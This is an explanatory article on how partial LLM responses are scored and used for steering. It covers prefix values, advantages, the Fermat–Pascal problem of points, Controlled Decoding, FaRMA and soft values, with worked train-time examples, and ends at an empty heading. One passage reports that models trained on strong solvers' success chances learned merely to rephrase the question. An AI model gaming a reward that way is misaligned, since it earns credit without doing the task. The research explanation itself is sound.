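# Can an unfinished response be better or worse than another?

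## What a score for an unfinished response could mean

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, writes its answer to a request one short piece of text at a time. Developers often want to score the quality of that answer before it is complete. They use these scores to steer the model towards better text, find the step where a solution went wrong, or stop a harmful answer partway through. These uses all assume that one unfinished response can be better than another, even though the same opening can lead to a good or bad answer.

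Suppose someone asks, "My train leaves at 9.40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When do I arrive?" One answer begins "Two hours after 9.40 is 11.40. That leaves 35 minutes, so". Another begins "You will be there by noon. To check,". Most readers would prefer the first opening to the second, which already contains a mistake. But the first answer then ends "you arrive at 12.05", while the second ends "9.40 plus 2 hours 35 minutes is 12.15, so noon was too early." The correct time is 12.15, so the second answer now ranks higher.

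Neither opening changed between the two judgements, so either the readers were wrong at the halfway point or they were judging something different at the end. To tell which, we need to know how a model writes and what a score on its writing measures.

### Tokens, rewards and comparisons

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), "learning" can be a single token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing", and the model Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens to choose from. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token, given the request and everything it has written so far. The software then samples by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software draws a special end-of-response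 token or the text reaches a length limit. The text up to any point is a prefix, and a whole response that begins with it is one of its completions.

Write x for the request and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response y. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model draws each token at random, so the same prefix can lead to different endings. The careful opening might lead to 12.15 in most completions and to 12.05 in a few.

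A reward, R(x, y), is a number that measures how good a complete response is. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) sets out the standard formal description, in which the whole reward arrives with the end-of-response token and every earlier token earns zero. A prefix therefore has no reward of its own. To score it, we have to derive its score from the rewards of its completions or use some other standard.

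A program can score a response to the train question 1 or 0 by comparing its final time with 12.15. Many other requests can't be checked this way. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. One response offers an apology and a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. For such requests, developers collect people's choices between pairs of complete responses and train a second model, the reward model, to give scores that fit those choices.

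The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, the latent reward, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. This formula can be derived by assuming that people perceive each score with a random error, independent from one response to the next, that follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. A pair adds about 0.13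 to this total if the winner leads by two points, and about 2.13 if the loser leads by two points.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the choices do not completely determine the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given request leaves every predicted choice the same. A score of 3 is therefore uninformative without the scores of other responses to the same request. Training also uses only whole responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that a reward model produces an output at every token, but that the usual method uses only the output at the last token.

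When developers then train the language model for high reward, they normally subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new model's probability / original model's probability) over responses that the new model writes.

### The value of a prefix and the advantage of a token

The most common way to carry a reward back to a prefix is to average. The value of a prefix is the average reward of its completions:

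V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ R(x, y) | x, y₁…yₜ ]

The symbol E stands for the average over all the ways the text might continue, each weighted by its probability. The continuation policy is the rule or model that supplies those probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is the chance of a correct answer.

Suppose the model would finish the careful opening correctly nine times in ten and the hasty one six times in ten. Their values are then 0.9 and 0.6. On this interpretation, the readers were right to prefer the careful opening at the halfway point, because it was more likely to lead to a correct answer. The careful answer then turned out to be one of the few that end badly, but that doesn't refute the ranking, just as one wet afternoon doesn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain.

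The advantage of a token is the amount by which it raises or lowers the value:

A(yₜ₊₁) = V(x, y₁…yₜ₊₁) − V(x, y₁…yₜ)

When the careful answer ends with "12.05", the value falls from 0.9 to 0, so the tokens in that ending have a combined advantage of −0.9. The correction in the hasty answer has an advantage of +0.4. The advantages of all the tokens in a response add up to its final reward minus the value before the first token, so they divide credit for the result among the tokens. The arbitrary ten points don't affect advantages, because a constant added to every score cancels in the subtraction.

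Developers care about this division of credit because training on outcomes alone is crude. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that the common methods give the same credit to every token of a response. Such a method would reward the false "by noon" as much as the correction, and it would punish the careful answer's correct first step as much as its slip.

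Values are hard to estimate well. Manvi and colleagues attribute this to an estimator needing information about both what earns reward and how the model will continue. They trained three estimators on mathematics problems. One received only the problem and the text so far, one also received the correct answer, and one received other attempts by the same model at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The correct answer establishes what earns reward but not how the model tends to continue. The estimator given the other attempts predicted outcomes best, and it was still ahead at the end of training.

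They then compared the estimates with values measured by brute force. They had the model write eight new continuations (rollouts) from each of nine evenly spaced points in 16 responses, and averaged the results. In the middle third of a response, the estimator without extra information had an average squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for the one that saw other attempts. The first figure is worse than always guessing one half, which can never give a squared error above 0.25. Eight rollouts give only a coarse measurement, and the experiment used one small model, but the result suggests that the text of a half-finished solution is a weak guide to its value unless one also knows which model will finish it.

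That dependence is part of the definition. Nikulkov cautions that the expected final reward is "not intrinsic prefix quality". If a model that always redoes its arithmetic continued the hasty opening, the value of the same text might rise from 0.6 to 0.99. *Know What You Don't Know*, a 2025 paper on models that score partial solutions, accordingly defines the chance of success under a specified language model. It also reports that current scorers often overestimate that chance. Overestimates don't affect a ranking if they leave the order of the prefixes unchanged, but they do matter to someone deciding whether a prefix is worth finishing at all.

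### The problem of points

People were working out the value of unfinished games long before there were language models. In the problem of points, two gamblers each stake 32 pistoles, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. They have to stop when one player leads by 2 to 1, and the problem is how they should divide the money.

Luca Pacioli, an Italian mathematician, proposed in 1494 that players should divide the stakes in proportion to the rounds they have won. A player leading 2 to 1 would get 42⅔ pistoles. The rule seems unfair when play stops after a single round, because the winner of that round gets everything.

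The French mathematicians Fermat and Pascal found the lasting solution in their letters of 1654 (*Fermat and Pascal on Probability*). They looked at the rounds that the players had not yet played. Pascal considered one round at a time, starting with a player who leads 2 to 1. If the leader wins the next round, he gets all 64 pistoles. If he loses it, the score is 2 to 2 and each player should take back 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 pistoles. The players should halve the other 32 because "the risk is equal", which gives the leader 48 and the opponent 16. Pascal then used this result to work out how to divide the money at earlier scores.

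| Score when play stops | Leader's share after winning the next round | Leader's share after losing the next round | Fair share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 64 | 32 | 48 |
| 2 to 0 | 64 | 48 | 56 |
| 1 to 0 | 56 | 32 | 44 |

Each fair share is the average of the two shares possible after the next round. Similarly, the value of a prefix is the average of the values possible after the next token, weighted by the probability of each token.

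The figure of 48 assumes even odds. If the leader instead wins only one round in four, the opponent has a 9/16 chance of winning two rounds running and taking the stakes, so the leader's fair share drops to 28 pistoles, less than half of the total. If the leader wins three rounds in four, the share is 60. The score is 2 to 1 in every case, so the player who is ahead on rounds can still be in the worse position.

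Even when each player is equally likely to win each throw, the fair division of the stakes in an unfinished game also depends on how the game would be finished, as Fermat and Pascal found with three players. The first needs one more point, the other two need two each, and the stakes are 27 pistoles. If the players must complete three more throws, and two players who both reach their target split the stakes, the shares are 16, 5½ and 5½. If play ends as soon as somebody wins, they are 17, 5 and 5. Fermat's method counted all the ways a fixed number of throws could fall, and Pascal feared it would lead to the first division. Fermat replied that whatever happens after a player has won doesn't count, so his method also gave 17, 5 and 5.

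The value of an unfinished response depends partly on when it must stop. A half-written proof with room for thousands more tokens has a different value from the same half-proof with room for fifty. The value also depends on which model writes the rest. A developer might score an opening using continuations from the model in training, or from a stronger model that will take over the draft. Two developers who choose differently can rank the same pair of openings in opposite orders without either making an error.

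### Four meanings of "this start is better"

Pacioli's rule and Pascal's differ in what they measure as well as in accuracy. Pacioli's measures what has happened, while Pascal's measures what is likely to happen. People who compare unfinished responses can mean either of these, or something else.

A high score may mean that the text so far is good. In this sense, the careful opening is better than the hasty one because all its statements are true, while the hasty one contains a false statement. A judge can check this without assuming anything about the rest of the response. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) interprets the scores of a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, as the probability that the step is correct. However, the training labels mark only the first wrong step, because after an error it may be unclear what would make a later step correct.

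A score may mean how likely the response is to end well, which is its value under some continuation policy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the chance of a correct final answer given the text so far. Both papers call their scorers process reward models, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* acknowledges in a footnote that the literature uses the name in both senses. The two senses can rank the same openings differently. If the words "To check," reliably lead to a full recalculation, the hasty opening could have the higher chance of success even though it contains the only false statement. A scorer that looks for errors would then score the careful opening higher, while one that estimates the chance of success would score the hasty opening higher.

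The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sorts scorers by the question each is used to answer: "Are the reasoning steps sound?" for process reward models, and "Does this answer end up correct?" for models trained on final outcomes. Lambert adds that the boundary blurs in practice, since developers can also label individual steps by running continuations from them and counting how many succeed.

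A person may also mean that the response could still end very well. At 2 to 1, either gambler can still win all 64 pistoles, so the two positions are equal by this standard, although their average worth is 48 and 16. Both train openings can still reach 12.15. The appropriate standard depends on what happens next. Someone who must accept whatever ending comes should use the average. If they can instead generate many endings and keep the best, they have reason to use the best-completion value, which is the reward of the best response that the prefix still allows, or a soft value, which lies between the average and the best. Developers may train a prefix scorer, a model that outputs a score for any prefix, to estimate any of these.

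Finally, the opening may already have done its reader some good or harm. Chatbots usually show their text as they write it. A traveller who reads "You will be there by noon" might message a friend to come to the station at twelve, and put the phone away before the correction appears. A reward that looks only at the final time cannot register this. If rewards and costs can fall due along the way, the expected total for a response has two parts:

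expected total = reward received so far + expected reward still to come

Lambert defines a value function by the second part, the reward that remains. This is the right quantity for choosing the next token, since no token can undo what the reader has already seen, but it is incomplete for comparing two openings. Suppose the hasty opening always ends in the correct time, so its remaining reward is 1, and the wasted trip to the station subtracts 0.5 from the total reward. The hasty opening then scores higher than the careful one on remaining reward alone, 1 to 0.9, but lower when the trip is counted, 0.5 to 0.9.

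## Steering a frozen model with a score on each prefix

Developers can change what a language model writes while keeping its weights frozen. They train a prefix scorer and, as the model writes, use it to score the text so far with each candidate next token added. They then raise the probability of tokens that lead to higher scores. Because the score has an exact definition here, it is possible to check whether that definition still holds once the score starts to influence the text.

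### Predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted to make a frozen model produce text with a chosen property, such as a formal tone. They used Bayes' rule:

P(next token | text so far, property) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(property | text so far, next token)

The sign ∝ means the products must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. The frozen model supplies the first factor. A small classifier estimates the second, the chance that the finished text will have the property.

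The hasty answer to the train question has reached "You will be there by noon. To check,". Suppose the property is a correct arrival time and there are only three possible next tokens. The model gives "add" a probability of 0.2, "9.40" 0.5 and "noon" 0.3, and the chances of a correct ending after these tokens are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each token's probability by its chance of a correct ending gives 0.18, 0.30 and 0.12. Dividing these by their total of 0.6 gives new probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%.

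Because the classifier predicts the finished text, the method can favour a word because of the text likely to follow it. In a test with space as the topic, the steered model wrote about a "mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on the list of space words, but it led easily to "Earth", which was. Yang and Klein also gave the model the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. The original model, GPT-2 Medium, never succeeded, a version retrained for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and the steered model succeeded 44% of the time. The automatic check was narrow, since Shakespeare's own lines passed it only 45% of the time.

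### The best next token

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea from yes-or-no properties to any numerical reward. The reward again comes only at the end of the response, and the value of a prefix is the expected reward if the original model writes the rest.

They define the advantage of a rule for choosing the next token as the average value after that token minus the value before it. One token can raise or lower the value, but under the original model these changes average to zero, so the model has zero advantage over itself. In the train example, its average value after the next token is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is also the value before the token. A rule therefore needs different probabilities to have a positive advantage.

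Changing the probabilities too much can damage the model's writing in ways that the reward misses. Mudgal and colleagues therefore subtract the KL divergence from the original model and look for the probabilities π that maximise

J(π) = λ · advantage(π) − KL(π ‖ p)

Here p stands for the original probabilities, and λ sets how much a gain in value counts against drift. Write V for the value now and V(z) for the value after token z. Written out in full, the objective is

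J(π) = Σ π(z) [ λ(V(z) − V) + log( p(z) / π(z) ) ]

Now define q(z) = p(z) · e^(λV(z)) / Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q for p gives

J(π) = −KL(π ‖ q) + log Z − λV

The last two terms don't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The best choice is therefore π = q, which multiplies each original probability by e^(λV(z)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

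| Next token | Original probability | Value after the token | Probability × e^(5 × value) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add" | 0.20 | 0.9 | 18.0 | 0.59 |
| "9.40" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 0.33 |
| "noon" | 0.30 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.07 |

With λ = 5, the average value after the token rises from 0.60 to 0.76. The KL divergence is 0.41, so J is 5 × 0.164 − 0.41, or about 0.41. Always choosing "add" would raise the average value to 0.9, but the KL divergence would be 1.61 and J would fall to −0.11. That is worse than leaving the original probabilities alone, which gives a J of zero.

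Scoring every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most likely tokens at each step. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still uses this kind of shortcut with the exponential rule.

### Two ways to train the scorer

The formula needs values that nobody knows in advance. One way to train a scorer to estimate them is to let the original model write many responses, score each finished response, and copy that score onto all of its prefixes. Training then reduces the squared difference between the scorer's output and the copied score. Yang and Klein labelled their training prefixes this way, using the property of the finished text as the label.

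The copied label is crude for any single response. Every prefix of the hasty answer, including "You will be there by noon", receives a 1 if the answer ends with the right time and a 0 if it ends with the wrong time. The true value after "To check," is 0.6, so the label for that prefix is always off by 0.4 or 0.6.

The errors cancel over many responses. Six in ten continuations from this prefix end correctly, so an output of v has an average squared error of

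0.6(v − 1)² + 0.4v² = (v − 0.6)² + 0.24

The 0.24 is the variance of the outcomes, which no choice of v can reduce, so the error is smallest at v = 0.6, the true value. Mudgal and colleagues prove more generally that, on average, copied scores push the scorer's weights in the same direction as the true values would. The proof requires the original model to have written the responses. If another model wrote them, the scorer would learn that model's chances of success.

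The second method uses the Bellman identity, under which the value of an unfinished prefix is the average of the values after the next token. The value of a finished response is its reward. After "To check," the training target is the average of the scorer's own estimates for "add", "9.40" and "noon", weighted by the original model's probabilities. Once those estimates are accurate, the target is 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. The reward directly sets the target only at the end of a response, and it affects the estimates for earlier prefixes as training continues. The training responses can come from any model, but the developer needs the original model's next-token probabilities. The method's own weakness is that errors in the estimates for later prefixes carry over into the targets for earlier ones.

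When Mudgal and colleagues used the two scorers to predict the length of finished responses, the one trained on copied scores was much noisier. But on pairs of responses that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness, both scorers picked the preferred response about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model.

### Choosing a block at a time

A common alternative to steering is best-of-K, in which the model writes K complete responses and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. It works well, but the user has to wait for all K responses to finish.

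Blockwise selection applies the same idea to parts of a response. The original model writes K continuations of M tokens each, and the software keeps the one that gives the highest-scoring prefix, then repeats from there. For the same K, this generates about as much text as best-of-K, but the first block is ready once the continuations reach M tokens. It also discards poor continuations before they become full responses.

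Mudgal and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They compared it with best-of-K and with PPO, DPO and IPO, three methods that retrain the model itself. They measured how much each method gained for a given KL divergence from the original model.

The first task was to write longer replies to Reddit conversations. Blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with K = 50. The paper reports a saving of up to ten times. But length is an unusually easy reward to predict from a prefix, because a reply that already has 300 tokens can't end up shorter.

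The other two tasks were harder. For helpful and harmless dialogue, steering one token at a time improved little on the baselines. Blockwise selection improved on them substantially but didn't match best-of-K. For summaries of Reddit posts, blockwise selection beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-K. The tenfold saving therefore doesn't carry over to rewards that depend on human judgement.

The scorer also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, roughly matching best-of-K. On a model already trained with DPO, blockwise selection needed K = 8 to match its result with K = 32 on the original model. Smaller blocks generally did worse, although the tests used blocks of at most 32 tokens.

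### Results in 2025 and 2026

Models that reason at length before answering have made much larger blocks practical. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on 2.5 million solutions to mathematics problems, labelling each token with the solution's final result. They used the scorer to guide a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from four high-school competitions. The model generated two possible next blocks for each partial solution, and the search kept the one with the higher score. The final answer was then chosen by a vote weighted by the scores of the completed solutions.

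With a budget of 256 solutions per problem, this method answered 45.7% of the problems correctly. Majority voting reached 39.7%, and a single attempt reached 19.4%. Weighting the votes with the same scorer, without using it to guide partial solutions, reached 43.2%. So about 3.5 points of the six-point gain over majority voting came from scoring finished answers, and about 2.5 came from choosing between unfinished ones. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best out of sizes from 16 to 16,384.

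*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) applies prefix scores to safety, replacing the exponential rule with a threshold. The method rejects any token after which the estimated chance of a safe response falls below a set level, and keeps the probabilities of the remaining tokens in their original proportions. On three sets of prompts, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. Controlled Decoding reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% on the same sets, but at the mildest of the five strengths used elsewhere in the paper. The language model that judged the results had also labelled the scorer's training data.

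A model's internal state already contains some of the information a scorer needs. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) reports that a linear readout of a reasoning model's internal state can predict which candidate next tokens are more likely to lead to a correct answer. Choosing tokens with this readout improved the chance of success in controlled tests. Similarly, Luo and Pan (2026) found in *Represented but Not Used* that models acting over many steps represented the future value of their actions but didn't reliably choose the better ones. A controller that used this information improved the results.

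### When the original model no longer writes the ending

The value in Controlled Decoding is calculated as if the original model writes everything after the next token. In practice, the software steers every later token too. The average value of 0.76 in the train example would therefore be the traveller's chance of a correct answer only if the steering stopped after one token.

If the scores are exact for the original model, the steered model's true chance of success from any prefix is at least that prefix's score. Einbinder and colleagues prove this for their threshold rule by working backwards from the end of the response. Removing low-value tokens at the last step can't reduce the average result, so the prefix before that step is worth at least as much as it was under the original model. The same argument applies to each earlier step. It also works for the exponential rule, which moves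 probability towards tokens with higher values.

A higher minimum score doesn't necessarily mean a better prefix. A prefix with a score of 0.5 may be a better place to start than one with a score of 0.6 if steering can improve its result more.

In Yang and Klein's method, a score can be right for steering even if it is wrong as a forecast of how the steered model will do. If their classifier were exact, multiplying by its output at every step would reproduce the original model's responses with all the incorrect ones removed, so every answer would give the right time. The steered model's chance of success after "9.40" would then be 1, although the classifier's output is 0.6. Replacing 0.6 with 1 would give all three tokens the same multiplier, and the steering would stop.

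A similar result holds for numerical rewards. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact multiplier for balancing the reward of the whole response against its total KL divergence. The multiplier is the average of e^(λR) over the original model's completions, where R is the final reward. The logarithm of this average, divided by λ, is a soft value. Controlled Decoding instead averages the rewards first and then applies the exponential. This is optimal when one token is steered and the original model generates the rest, but generally not when every token is steered.

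In the train example with λ = 5, the whole-response multiplier gives the three tokens probabilities of about 30%, 50% and 20%, almost the same as under Yang and Klein's rule. Controlled Decoding gives 59%, 33% and 7%. It steers more strongly because it adjusts each token's probabilities as if no later token will be steered.

The measurements in *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fit this, and the paper also constructs a case in which average values favour the wrong option. On competition mathematics problems, steering Llama 3.1 8B with average values raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 45.3%, with a KL divergence of 26.8 from the unsteered model. Steering with soft values raised it to 46.7%, with a KL divergence of 8.7. The accuracies are close, so the main drawback of average values in this test was that they moved the model further than necessary from its original behaviour.

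The mismatch matters little when steering is weak, because the steered model continues much as the original would. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) use this to argue that a model which needs only a small change doesn't need its values re-estimated repeatedly. Their method roughly matched best-of-128 on summaries and dialogue with at most a sixth of the computation. The mismatch matters more when steering is strong, or when someone reads the score as the actual chance of a good ending.

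Strong steering also makes the scores less reliable. It leads to prefixes that the original model rarely writes, so a scorer trained only on that model's text has few examples of them to learn from. Einbinder and colleagues calculate how far errors in the scores can distort the exponential rule. With λ = 5 and scores wrong by up to 0.1, as much as 24% of the probability can end up on the wrong tokens in a single step.

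Small scoring errors can also accumulate over a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a model writes the letters a, b and c at random and the aim is to avoid c. Correct steering would choose a and b equally often. If the score is 10% too high after every a, the letter a appears 52.4% of the time. In 10,000 letters, that is about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. Their remedy is to sometimes delete the last token and try again, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

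Another remedy is to retrain the scorer on steered text. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a scorer on the original model's responses. They then used it to steer the model and retrained it on the new responses and their rewards. The new scores reflect how the steered model tends to finish. Steering with them changes the responses again, so the scores are always one round behind, but the gap shrinks if each round changes the responses less than the last.

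On dialogue, the average reward was 2.82 after one round, about 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, the second round raised it only from 4.25 to 4.3. Training took about eight times as much computation as the method of Yang and Klein. The procedure also can't find good responses that the original model would rarely write, because it still chooses among that model's likely continuations.

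Zhou and colleagues repeat training differently, by letting the steered model write up to a random point and having the original model finish the response. The scorer learns about the prefixes that steering reaches, but it still learns to predict the original model's distribution of rewards, from which they calculate the soft value. A second round raised accuracy by about one percentage point on each of two sets of mathematics problems, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

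## Average ending or best ending: a case where the ranking reverses

Steering with average values can lead a model away from the opening of its best answer. Rashid, Wu and colleagues prove this in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) with two prefixes that differ only in their last token. Prefix A has two possible endings, with rewards of 6 and −6, and the original model writes each half the time. Prefix B always leads to an ending with a reward of 4.

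| Prefix | Average reward of its endings | Reward of its best ending |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 4 |

B has the higher average value, but A has the higher best-completion value. Even if more training data let a scorer like the one used in Controlled Decoding learn the averages exactly, it would still rank B first.

Rashid and colleagues blame the scorer's dependence on the original model. Steering is meant to improve on that model, so they think it makes no sense to judge a prefix by how that model would finish it. They argue that a prefix's value should depend only on the rewards of the whole responses that begin with it, and they set it to the highest of those rewards.

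### Training on the best ending

Nobody can find the best ending by trying them all. With 128,000 tokens to choose from, there are about two thousand trillion ways to write just the next three. Rashid and colleagues instead train the scorer to satisfy a condition that links each prefix to the prefixes one token longer:

V(y₁…yᵢ) = max over yᵢ₊₁ of V(y₁…yᵢ₊₁)

If this holds everywhere, and a finished response's score is its reward, then every prefix's score is the reward of its best completion. The text just before A and B diverge scores 6, A scores 6 and B scores 4. The condition is the Bellman identity with a maximum in place of the average, so the scores don't depend on the original model's probabilities.

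FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment) alternates between ordinary Bradley-Terry training on pairs of whole responses and training on prefixes of the preferred responses, which reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. The scorer outputs a score for every possible next token at once, so finding the maximum takes little compute. With unlimited data and a flexible enough scorer, no prefix can then score higher than the prefixes of the best response.

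The tests used small models, with 1 billion parameters for summaries of Reddit posts and 2.8 billion for dialogue. A separate reward model scored the results. CARDS, one of the methods compared, scores longer segments of text and rewrites those that fall below a threshold.

| Method | Reward, summaries | Minutes for 100 summaries | Reward, dialogue | Minutes for 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
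| No steering | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Controlled Decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 | 27 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 | 5 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 17 | 1.92 | 20 |
| DPO (retrains the model) | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 | 2 |
| PPO (retrains the model) | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 | 2 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.22, so FaRMA clearly leads Controlled Decoding on summaries, but most of the differences in dialogue are not clear. CARDS did much better with a higher threshold and more time, reaching 2.60 on summaries in 78 minutes and 2.81 on dialogue in 50 minutes.

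These results don't isolate the effect of replacing the average with the maximum, because FaRMA learned from people's choices between responses, while the Controlled Decoding scorer learned from responses the original model wrote. The speedup comes from scoring all the next tokens together, which cut model calls per summary from 663 to 107.

*Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) reports a later test on correcting grammar. FaRMA's average reward was 3.53, compared with 3.02 for the same model without steering (p = 0.030). PARGS, which applies Bradley-Terry training directly to prefixes, scored 2.96, but its difference from FaRMA was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). The test did not include Controlled Decoding.

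### An ending that nobody would write

Using the best-completion value means assuming that the writer will find the best ending. That is reasonable for prefix A, since the original model finds it half the time. But suppose only one in a million of A's endings earned 6 and all the others earned −6. A's best-completion value would still be 6 and A would rank above B, even though someone who drew a thousand endings from A would have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one that earned 6.

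The problem is worse when a model can retract what it has written. After telling the traveller "You will be there by noon", a response can continue "No, that's wrong. You arrive at 12.15." If the reward depends only on the final time, almost any opening can lead to full reward, even an irrelevant one. These openings all have a best-completion value of 1, so the value can't be used to rank them. Some models learn to retract routinely. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to write a special token when it has taken a wrong step and then return to an earlier partial solution. The values differ again if too little room is left for a correction, or if the reward also takes the false statement into account.

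A very capable writer has much the same effect. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) scores each step of a mathematics solution by how much it changes another model's chance of reaching the right answer. A strong model can succeed from almost any prefix, so its chance barely changes, whether the step is useful or merely restates the question. Models trained on strong solvers' chances of success only rephrased the question. In a simpler task, writing a hidden sequence of tokens, solvers of medium strength gave useful scores, while weak solvers failed from nearly every prefix and strong ones succeeded from nearly every prefix.

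With repeated attempts, a weak writer can perform like a strong one. If the chance of success from a prefix is p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. The two train openings had chances of 0.9 and 0.6. With two attempts these become 0.99 and 0.84, and with ten both are above 0.999.

So a useful value has to depend on which model will write the ending. Rashid and colleagues are still right that the average ranks A and B badly for a steered model, because that model can avoid most of the −6 endings. A value can account for this and still depend partly on the original model.

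### Between the average and the best

The soft value of a prefix does this. It is

S = (1/λ) · log E[ e^(λR) ]

where R is the final reward and the average is over the original model's endings. When λ is close to zero, e^(λR) is close to 1 + λR, and S is close to the plain average. When λ is large, the highest reward dominates the sum. If that reward is M and has probability p, then S is close to M − log(1/p)/λ, which approaches M as λ grows. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, describe the same range from average to maximum, using β for 1/λ.

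| λ | Soft value of A | Soft value of B |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.70 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.97 | 4 |
| 0.34 | 4.01 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4.62 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.31 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.86 | 4 |
| no limit | 6 | 4 |

B's value never changes because its reward is certain. A overtakes it when (e^(6λ) + e^(−6λ))/2 = e^(4λ), at λ ≈ 0.34.

The term log(1/p)/λ is a penalty for rarity. At even odds it is 0.69/λ. If A's good ending had a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty would be 13.8/λ, and A would not overtake B until λ reached about 6.9. The best-completion value does not include this penalty, however rare the ending is.

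The formula comes from the problem of choosing whole responses. Suppose we choose a writer to maximize the average reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the original model, counted over everything still to be written. The algebra is the same as for a single token, with complete endings in place of tokens. The optimal writer multiplies the original probability of each ending by e^(λR), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Its score on this objective is the soft value.

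For prefix A with λ = 0.5, this writer chooses the good ending 99.75% of the time and averages 5.97. The KL divergence is 0.68, which gives a penalty of 1.35 and leaves 4.62, as in the table. The soft value therefore already includes the penalty for future drift, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the soft value approaches the best a writer could achieve with no penalty.

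Controlled Decoding uses the plain average because it optimises one token at a time. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than one over whole responses. The two prefixes illustrate the drawback when the software keeps steering. Suppose the original model chooses A and B equally often, λ is 1, and the software uses the same kind of score again when it writes A's ending.

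| Score for the prefix | Chance of choosing A | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2% | 4.04 | 0.62 | 3.42 |
| Soft value | 79% | 5.57 | 0.72 | 4.85 |
| Best completion | 88% | 5.76 | 0.94 | 4.82 |

Using the plain average works badly because A is then almost never chosen, although the steered model would almost never write A's bad ending. Using the best completion gives A twice the weight that the soft value does, because it doesn't factor in how often the original model writes the good ending, which is only half the time. This does little harm here, but it would do much more if the good ending were rare.

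Zhou and colleagues use a similar example to argue against average values. One option always earns 0.1, while the other has a 5% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so steering by averages increasingly favours the certain option as λ grows. The risky option's soft value overtakes that of the certain option at λ ≈ 1.37, and with strong steering by soft values the model takes the risky option and then reaches the reward of 1.

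In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, stronger steering with average values quickly moved the model far from its original behaviour, and accuracy eventually fell below that of the unsteered model. Steering with soft values was more stable. But the two methods did about equally well on a path-finding task, in which several paths leave a central point and only one reaches the goal. The original model picked a path at random and followed it to the end, so the first step settled the result. After that step, the average, soft and best values were all close to 1 or all close to 0.

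### How many endings, and what they cost

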